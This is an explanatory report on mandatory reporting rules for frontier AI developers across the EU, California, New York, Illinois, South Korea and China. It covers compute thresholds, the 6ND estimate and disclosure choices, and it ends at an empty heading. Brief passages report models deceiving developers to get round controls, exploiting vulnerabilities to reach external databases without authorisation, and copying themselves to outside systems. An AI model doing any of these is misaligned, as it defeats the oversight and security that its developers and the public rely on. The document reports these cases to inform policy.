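# Mandatory reporting rules for large AI models: how to design them and when to coordinate with other countries

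## What reporting rules are and where they exist

A mandatory reporting rule for artificial intelligence legally requires a developer, the company that trains a model, to give specified information about its models to a government or the public. Such a rule does not by itself forbid any model or require companies to get permission. The American and European rules apply to a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. As of December 2026, such rules are in force in the European Union, California, South Korea and China. New York and Illinois begin applying theirs on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had a rule from 2023 until early 2025 and now relies on voluntary cooperation.

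### Large models and training compute

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. US state laws identify the relevant models by their generality. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. This definition easily covers the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but not a program that only reads X-rays. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model". *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, reproduces the legal definition, which is also based on generality and competence across a wide range of tasks. EU law puts the most capable of these models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which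 carries the heaviest duties.

A definition based on generality alone would cover a great many small models, so the laws also use a measure of size, usually training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

The operation count is a total, but it is easy to confuse with a speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used both, setting a total of 10^26 operations for a model and a rate of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running at that rate would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the total. Even a specialist comparison of state and international rules, *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, expands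 FLOPs as operations "per second". In a statute, that error would make the threshold measure the speed of a computer instead of the amount of computation used to train a model.

### Licences, safety standards and liability

Under a licensing rule, a company needs an authority's permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the idea has since lost support in the United States. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before release.

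The 2026 order is not a reporting rule either, because a company may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. It notes that earlier agreements between the government's standards institute and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, left out other frontier companies and gave the public no view of the testing. The plainest argument for a legal duty to report is that a government with a voluntary scheme learns least about the companies most reluctant to share information.

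California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, but sets no particular standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A safety standard would prescribe how a company must build or test a model, or how much risk is tolerable. On that reading, a company with weak precautions could comply by describing them accurately. However, large developers have to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they identify, measure and limit severe risks, and Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in it bind the company legally. The state therefore enforces a standard that the company wrote, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

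Liability rules determine who pays for harm. The New York act gives private parties no right to sue over violations and does not change other legal duties or remedies. An injured person would have to rely on existing law, perhaps with better evidence than before the act.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. This requirement resembles a licence but is closer to a business registration, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither statute makes a model's danger a ground for rejecting the statement. The agencies can, however, prescribe further contents.

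A government can also use other powers to act on what it learns from reports. According to CSIS, the federal government used an export control directive on 12 June 2026 to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Developers will probably consider this when deciding how much to put in a report.

### What companies report, and who reads it

Companies must file routine reports on a schedule or at a set stage, such as the start of training or a release, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They must file incident reports when a model has caused harm or escaped its limits. Officials can tell when a routine report is missing because every covered company owes one. Incident reports depend on the company detecting the event and recognising it as reportable, so a year without any may mean that no incidents occurred or that companies were not looking for them.

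SB 53 uses both kinds. The public gets the safety frameworks and a shorter transparency report for each new model. The state gets the rest through a confidential portal, described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Large developers file periodic summaries there of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of seeing. Developers also file incident reports there, and members of the public can too.

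The public learns very little about reported incidents. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor can see them, though anything a company calls a trade secret may be redacted. From 2027 the office will produce a report on the incidents it receives. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, both with anonymised and aggregated information.

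EU reporting is also meant for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for authorities or for these downstream businesses. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

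### What governments want the information for

The 2023 federal order was meant first to give the government an inventory. It called for information on current and planned training, on who held the weights of the largest models and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to expose dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and computing power. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, and the concerns it listed were about security: biological weapons, software exploits and models that copy themselves.

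New York's legislators stress early warning as the purpose of incident reports. They found that timely reports let the government monitor the situation if threatening capabilities emerge. The act's definitions only partly serve this aim, because three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or some other actual harm. Only the fourth can arise before harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Much of the warning will therefore have to come from the routine summaries on internal use.

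The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. Cal OES and the New York legislature acknowledge this in nearly identical words, but justify a mandatory rule on the ground that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. Both the New York and the Illinois acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so a misleading safety claim in a launch announcement can break the law. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

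Reports can also help other companies and regulators avoid repeating a failure, but only if they are detailed enough. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, calls for a root cause analysis, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The New York and Illinois statutes require a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description. An official could use these shorter reports to count incidents, but would need to ask further questions to work out why one happened. New York's office has the power to write rules requiring more information after an incident.

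### The evidence dilemma

Governments also want reports because they do not yet know what stricter rules should contain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early risk locking in policies that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm.

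On this account, SB 53 is a useful interim measure. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies verify the companies' claims, and later rules can draw on the reports.

This argument depends on the quality of the reports. If each company chooses its own format and level of detail, officials may end up with many summaries that are hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues see this risk and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Someone also has to change the law in response to the reports. SB 53 directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but those recommendations are not binding.

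The other difficulty is deciding when to tighten the rules. The Carnegie report describes models that have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, and it predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. One could take this as enough evidence for stricter rules now. The Trump administration, by contrast, is worried about overregulation and actively opposes state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS. The Carnegie report takes a middle position, calling SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last.

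One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-wrote the 2025 California report that first set out "trust but verify", and now works at Anthropic. Another has moved to the state office that receives the reports. These ties are a reason to want outside evidence that SB 53 is producing the knowledge it is meant to produce, though they don't weaken the logic of the dilemma.

### The rules and their status in December 2026

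In order of adoption, the main rules stand as follows.

- **China's filing system:** in force. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers of public services that could sway public opinion carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice they wait for the filing to clear before launch, which puts the system close to a licence.
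- **US Executive Order 14110:** revoked. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department ran the reporting duty. President Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms.
- **EU AI Act:** in force since 1 August 2024, according to EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley notes. The Commission's AI Office receives the reports and gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026.
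- **South Korea's AI Basic Act:** in force since 22 January 2026, a year after promulgation. Developers of the largest models submit the results of their safety measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT.
- **California SB 53:** in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The signing date was 29 September 2025, per the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services.
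- **New York's RAISE Act:** enacted, with effect from 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition of amendments, as the law firm Davis Polk recounts, and signed those on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
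- **Illinois SB 315:** enacted on 6 July 2026, with effect from 1 January 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and audit duties follow on 1 January 2028. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency, and incident reports also go to the Attorney General.

The American rules on this list are the least settled. CSIS lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress replace those laws with a lighter national framework.

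## Setting which models and companies must report

Most governments have decided who must report by setting a threshold for a model's training compute, and some have added one for the company's revenue. California, New York and Illinois all set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

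### The tests a law can use

Training compute is the usual starting point because developers have to plan it. A large training run ties up thousands of chips for months, so the company knows roughly how many operations the run will use before starting it. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models. The threshold can vary by type of model. Executive Order 14110 set it at 10^26 operations for general models but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, presumably because a much smaller model of that kind could be dangerous.

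A law can express nearly the same idea in money, as New York's act did in the version the governor signed in December 2025. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, a company counted as a large developer if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. The act exempted accredited colleges doing academic research.

A compute test can be roughly converted into a cost test. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 costs about $14 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to meet a cost test rises without anyone amending the rule. This suits a rule meant to follow the biggest spenders much better than one meant to cover every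 model above a given level of danger. A cost test also needs a rule for pricing compute, since a company that owns its chips can report lower costs than one that rents them.

Revenue is easier to check because it appears in company accounts. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) adds the revenue of a company's affiliates to its own, counting anyone that controls the company, is controlled by it or is under common control with it. A large firm therefore can't avoid the test by moving its model development into a subsidiary with no sales. But revenue tends to come after capability. A laboratory with billions of dollars of investment and no product has almost no revenue, and SB 53 uses the figure for the preceding calendar year. Such a laboratory would still have to meet the lighter duties if it had trained a model above the compute threshold.

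Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but someone has to run the tests, and the full results arrive only after training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows what a general measure might look like by fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale. In its equation, a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

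A legislator could write a value of C into law, but a line drawn among the leading models would separate models only a few months apart. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores depend on the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing the model may use while answering. A developer that wanted a low score could probably get one by putting little effort into the tests.

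Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the exchange of data but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

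The number of users measures how many people a faulty model could affect. The EU AI Act includes it among the criteria for identifying systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. But the number of users is a poor test for the dangers that most concern the American legislatures. It takes only one malicious user to misuse a model that can help design a biological weapon, and a count of customers would miss a model used only by its developer's staff.

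Finally, a regulator can designate models individually. The European Commission can place a model below the compute threshold in the systemic-risk category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This can bring in an efficient model that the numerical tests miss. But the regulator needs to know about the model before its developer has to file the fuller reports. The EU partly addresses this by requiring some documentation from every provider of a general-purpose model, and the Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for that wider group. Companies also dislike designation because they can't predict it, which is a reason to reserve it for exceptions and use a published threshold in ordinary cases.

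### How the existing rules combine the tests

| Rule | Line for the model | Line for the company | How the tests combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Compute creates a presumption that the provider can contest; the Commission can also designate models below the line |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Compute alone brings the lighter duties; compute and revenue together bring the heavier ones |
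| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue | As in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | None | The model must also use state-of-the-art technology and meet further criteria |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 (not enacted) | About $5 million spent on one model | About $100 million spent on foundation models in a year | The company must meet both |

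The California, New York and Illinois laws closely resemble one another. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (quoted in Goodwin, 2025), and it uses a revenue test to identify large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same two tiers in Illinois. New York's legislature amended its act to replace the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the New York act does not cover a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on another company's model.

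While California's bill was in the legislature, its sponsors raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also dropped coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold. Both changes were political compromises, and there is no sign that anyone derived the $500 million figure from an estimate of risk.

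South Korea's test is the narrowest in the table because a model has to meet every criterion, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. In September 2025 the science ministry said that no model in the world met the standard yet, although it expected some to soon, according to Asia Business Daily. The EU's test is much broader, because its compute threshold is one-tenth of South Korea's and a model below the threshold can still be designated. A provider that thinks its model should be an exception has to make the case for it.

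### Estimating a model's training compute

A standard approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) active for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

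Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This model is inside the EU line and well outside California's. A smaller model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to

C = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24

which is outside both. The smaller model would cross the EU line if its developer raised the training data to about 42 trillion tokens. The larger one would cross California's line at the same figure.

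An official can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip sustains per second and the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 90 days perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. If the developer declared only 3.6 × 10^25, the official would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. Asking takes little effort, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or experiments.

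### Whether a fixed compute line lasts

The strongest evidence against a fixed compute threshold comes from Anthropic, a company such thresholds are meant to cover. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the statement to Kaplan. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a comment there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. That seems likely, but Anthropic has not published totals for individual models.

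If even one Claude model exceeds 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. The duties for each frontier model would still not apply to its smaller models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

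Algorithmic efficiency explains much of the change. Developers keep finding better training methods, so the compute needed for a given level of capability falls. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast by assuming that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k describes how much extra compute improves capability, and b describes the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods for every size of model within a family, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k across the families was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly six, each year.

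At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take under 10^25 in about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29). A new model could then be as capable as one that triggered California's law but fall below even the EU's much lower threshold.

The 1.3 years is a rough figure. Estimates across the three Llama families range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction each year, and at the fiftyfold rate the tenfold drop takes seven months. When the researchers followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year. They also had to assume that the gain is the same at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Anthropic's disclosure gives no rate, but it makes the estimate of no reduction hard to believe.

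Whether the reporting threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to catch models with a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If methods improve sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. If the law is meant to cover only the few leading companies, the threshold has to rise as those companies spend more.

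American politicians and companies are now arguing over which models and companies should have to report. Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026), a Chinese article on the June proposals, also lists company thresholds of $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in AI research spending. In October, David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected to a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

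Both sides are right about the trend. A 10^26 threshold leaves out some very capable models, and a 10^25 threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. But Sacks is concerned about small companies, and a company-size test would protect them more directly than a higher compute threshold. That protection works only if the bill covers just the companies that meet both the compute test and a money test. If it joins the tests with "or", a startup can be covered on compute alone.

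Some people might suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its competitors. According to IT之家, McCandlish responds that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures. He also doesn't account for the fact that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of compliance more easily than a new one.

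### How many models the lines cover

A reporting office needs some idea of how many reports to expect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. The count probably dates from 2025, since it describes Google's Veo 2 video model, announced in December 2024, as recent. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 would by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

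*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at "a handful" now, about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure matches Epoch's, so it is probably the same projection rather than an independent estimate.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that these counts are too high, at least for its own models. Developers usually keep training compute secret, and where they publish no details, Epoch infers it from benchmark performance. If a developer has found more efficient methods, its model scores better than its compute would suggest, and the estimate is too high. For example, if methods have become six times more efficient in the past year, an analyst using last year's relation between compute and scores will estimate 3 × 10^26 operations for a model that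 used 5 × 10^25, and wrongly place it above California's threshold. Nesov, the LessWrong commenter, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series and now assumes about a quarter of that.

It is hard to say how far to correct the totals. Anthropic may be unusually efficient, in which case the estimates for other companies need less adjustment. There is also an error in the other direction, because the totals count only publicly disclosed models. The May 2025 projection of 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 should probably be lower, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. This uncertainty is itself a fairly good argument for a reporting rule, since a government currently has to choose its threshold by guessing which models it would cover.

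There will be far fewer companies than models, because each large developer releases several models a year. A forecast of 200 covered models therefore means many more release reports to read, but far fewer than 200 new safety frameworks.

### Models that are hard to classify

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further, to adapt it to a task or produce the next version. SB 53 counts the initial training run plus any later fine-tuning or material modification, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. A model that starts below the threshold can cross it after several rounds of further training. Counting is harder when a second company does the fine-tuning. If the original run counts towards the second company's total, a small business that lightly adapts a very large model could become a frontier developer. New York's exclusion covers companies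 that only use a model or build on top of it, but it is less clear whether it covers one that retrains the weights.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model above, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25. This exempts nearly every small business, but it also leaves out modifications that use little compute to remove a model's safety training.

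**Reinforcement learning.** The 6ND formula was made for pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate its own attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, before learning from them at the usual six. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model adds reinforcement learning on 25 trillion generated tokens, counting only the learning step brings the model's total to 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below California's 10^26 threshold. Counting generation as well brings it to 1.16 × 10^26, just above the threshold. The recitals of the AI Act, which guide its interpretation, include all compute meant to improve the model before deployment and give synthetic data generation as an example. Drafters elsewhere would benefit from copying this approach.

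Distillation uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model is then much more capable than its own training compute suggests. The December 2025 version of New York's act covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra. At the prices assumed earlier, that is about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU threshold. The amended act defines a frontier model by compute alone, which removed the only such provision among the laws in the table. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because distillation distorts the relation between compute and capability. A government that relied on their sixfold figure would therefore still underestimate how small a capable model can be.

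**Mixture-of-experts models.** These models contain many groups of parameters but use only a few groups for each token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, that was trained on 30 trillion tokens used about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. An official who used the total instead would get 7.2 × 10^25 and write to the company in error. The form on which developers declare their compute should have fields for both the total and active parameter counts.

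**Number formats.** The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their precision. Chips can usually perform at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could therefore double its count with the same chips in the same time, but the model would be nowhere near twice as good. This matters only near the threshold, but it is another reason to treat the threshold as approximate.

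Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how much compute was used to train it, so the American definitions, which rely on training compute, apply whether or not the weights are public. The AI Act exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. User numbers are of little use for deciding which open-weight models must be reported, because anyone can copy the files and run the model without telling the developer.

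**Internal models.** SB 53's definition applies as soon as training starts, so it covers a company that never releases its models. New York's act applies to developers that make their models available in the state, which could leave out a company that releases nothing. The AI Act's duties mostly depend on placing a model on the EU market. A government worried about what companies do with unreleased models needs a definition tied to training.

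### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can concede most of these problems because they need the threshold only to identify which developers must answer further questions. A small developer can find out with one multiplication that the rule does not apply, whereas a capability test would require it to pay for an evaluation to learn the same thing. A developer also can't get below a compute threshold by having its model do badly on a test. And because the company knows the compute figure in advance, the duty to report can begin before the model exists. The AI Act, for example, gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the threshold.

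The defence of compute thresholds holds only if the threshold is low. If it is too low, companies file some unnecessary reports and the government has to read them, but the provider of a harmless model can ask for an exemption, as in the EU. If it is too high, nobody learns about the models it misses. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a serious criticism of setting the threshold at 10^26, but a weaker criticism of using compute at all. A threshold of 10^25 would still be useful for some years, though probably fewer than legislators are used to.

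McCandlish goes somewhat further and wants policy to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run. The first two are not easy to write into a definition. A government could more easily require covered companies to report on them, then use those reports when it revises the reporting threshold.

### The case for regulating the company

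The alternative is to decide first which companies the rule covers. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on frontier research is likely to have models with dangerous capabilities, whether or not any single training run passed a given threshold. A rule that covers the company also covers its efficient, distilled and unreleased models without having to define each type. There is also less reason to argue over how to count reinforcement learning.

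American proposals are moving in this direction. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, would set duties based on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December, defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the last 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that this spending includes compute and staff pay. SB 27 would limit how companies use their compute, which goes far beyond reporting, but a reporting rule could use the same definition.

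Reporting rules based on research spending would cover well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, which rules based on revenue would miss. But research spending is harder to verify, because companies would have to separate frontier research from ordinary product work and would have some freedom in how they classify salaries and chips. Tax authorities that administer research credits face much the same problem and have not fully solved it.

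The more basic objection to a test based on company size is that a small company can make a dangerous model. If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold a year, a much poorer laboratory will be able to train in two or three years what only a billion-dollar one can train today, and the test would miss that model. A rule based only on company size would also require a large company to report every minor system it trains.

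The two approaches can be combined. SB 53 already does this, using compute to determine which developers are covered and revenue to determine how extensive their duties are. A version suited to the evidence of late 2026 might use research spending to identify the companies with the heavier duties, and a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations or lower to identify the models they must report individually. Smaller developers with models above the threshold would only have to file a short notice, which would take little effort. The government could also be given the power to designate a small company for the heavier duties if it had trained an unusually capable model, and the notices would help it identify which companies to consider.

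### How each law updates its line

The EU has the most flexible rules. The Commission can change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model while a revision is still under discussion. According to a draft described by the legal publisher Chambers, South Korea's threshold is in an enforcement decree, so the government can amend it without returning to the National Assembly.

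California's threshold is written into the statute, so only the legislature can change it. The Department of Technology's first yearly recommendation is due by 1 January 2027, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. The legislature removed that power as another concession to opponents, who understandably feared that an official could extend the law to them without a vote.

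New York and Illinois also wrote their figures into law. New York has already changed its company test once, in March 2026, but had to pass an amending act to do so. Executive Order 14110 instead made 10^26 a provisional figure, to be used until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it was then to update regularly. The order was revoked before anyone could learn much from this approach.

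California's timetable shows how slowly a threshold set in statute can change. If the department recommends a lower number on 1 January 2027 and the legislature adopts it that year, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, about 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall nearly sixtyfold over those 27 months. Legislators who don't want to give an agency full discretion could let it move the threshold only within fixed limits, for example between 10^24 and 10^26, and only after publishing its reasons. They could also write a schedule of reductions into the statute and require a vote to stop it, though any particular schedule would be risky because the efficiency estimates are uncertain.

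## Choosing what developers must disclose routinely

A routine report can cover any stage of a model's development and use, from buying chips to how the developer's own staff use the finished model. Some of this information is very useful to a government and nearly harmless if it leaks, while some would help a thief or a terrorist. Drafters therefore have to decide item by item what to ask for.

### What each kind of information is for

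A training plan gives the date of a run, the compute it will use and the kind of model the company expects to get. A government that receives the plan months ahead can find evaluators, alert the agencies that deal with biological weapons or hacking, and ask about security before there is a model to steal. If the plan leaked, it could help competitors by revealing the company's release schedule and much of its budget, though that harm fades once the model is on sale. Training methods stay valuable for longer, so disclosing them carries a greater commercial risk than disclosing dates.

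Details of computing clusters let officials check the compute a developer declares against its hardware. A leaked location would usually do little harm, since very large data centres are visible in satellite images and listed in planning records. Leaked floor plans and network layouts would be more useful to a saboteur.

Governments ask who owns and holds a model's weights because anyone with a copy can run the model and can often remove its safety training. After a theft, investigators need to know quickly how many copies existed and where. Because the American and European reports do not include the weights, a leak at the agency could not release a model, but it could reveal how the company protects one. A government can reduce this risk by asking what kind of attacker the defences should stop and leaving the details for an inspection. The EU's Code of Practice starts similarly, by having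 signatories define a security goal. Kodama and Chen say this goal must at least cover non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems.

Test results are the most direct evidence of how dangerous a model is. A security agency can use them to decide whether to run its own tests or prepare for misuse. But a score is hard to interpret without the test conditions. A tester who has a week with a heavily guarded model will find less than one who has a month with an unguarded version. The EU Code recommends giving testers at least twenty business days of access before release and, where security allows, a version with minimal guardrails. A reporting form should include the length of access and the level of safeguards next to the score. Full results would also do the most harm if leaked, because they show which harmful tasks the model does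 well and which attacks got past its safeguards. Leaked test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test.

Officials can judge a company's later conduct against its safety framework. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example framework with headings on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach higher risk tiers. That forecast would help a government plan its own testing capacity. The leading companies already publish their frameworks, so leaks are a small worry, except for any passages that would help someone evade monitoring.

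Release reports are public so that officials and customers can find out what has come onto the market, what it is for and whom to contact about it.

Reports on internal use cover models that a company's staff use before release or that the company never releases. Officials can use these reports to learn what the models can do and how they behave. If a report leaked, competitors and foreign intelligence services would learn that a stronger model exists and where its controls fail, making the model a more attractive target.

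### The Commerce Department's quarterly survey

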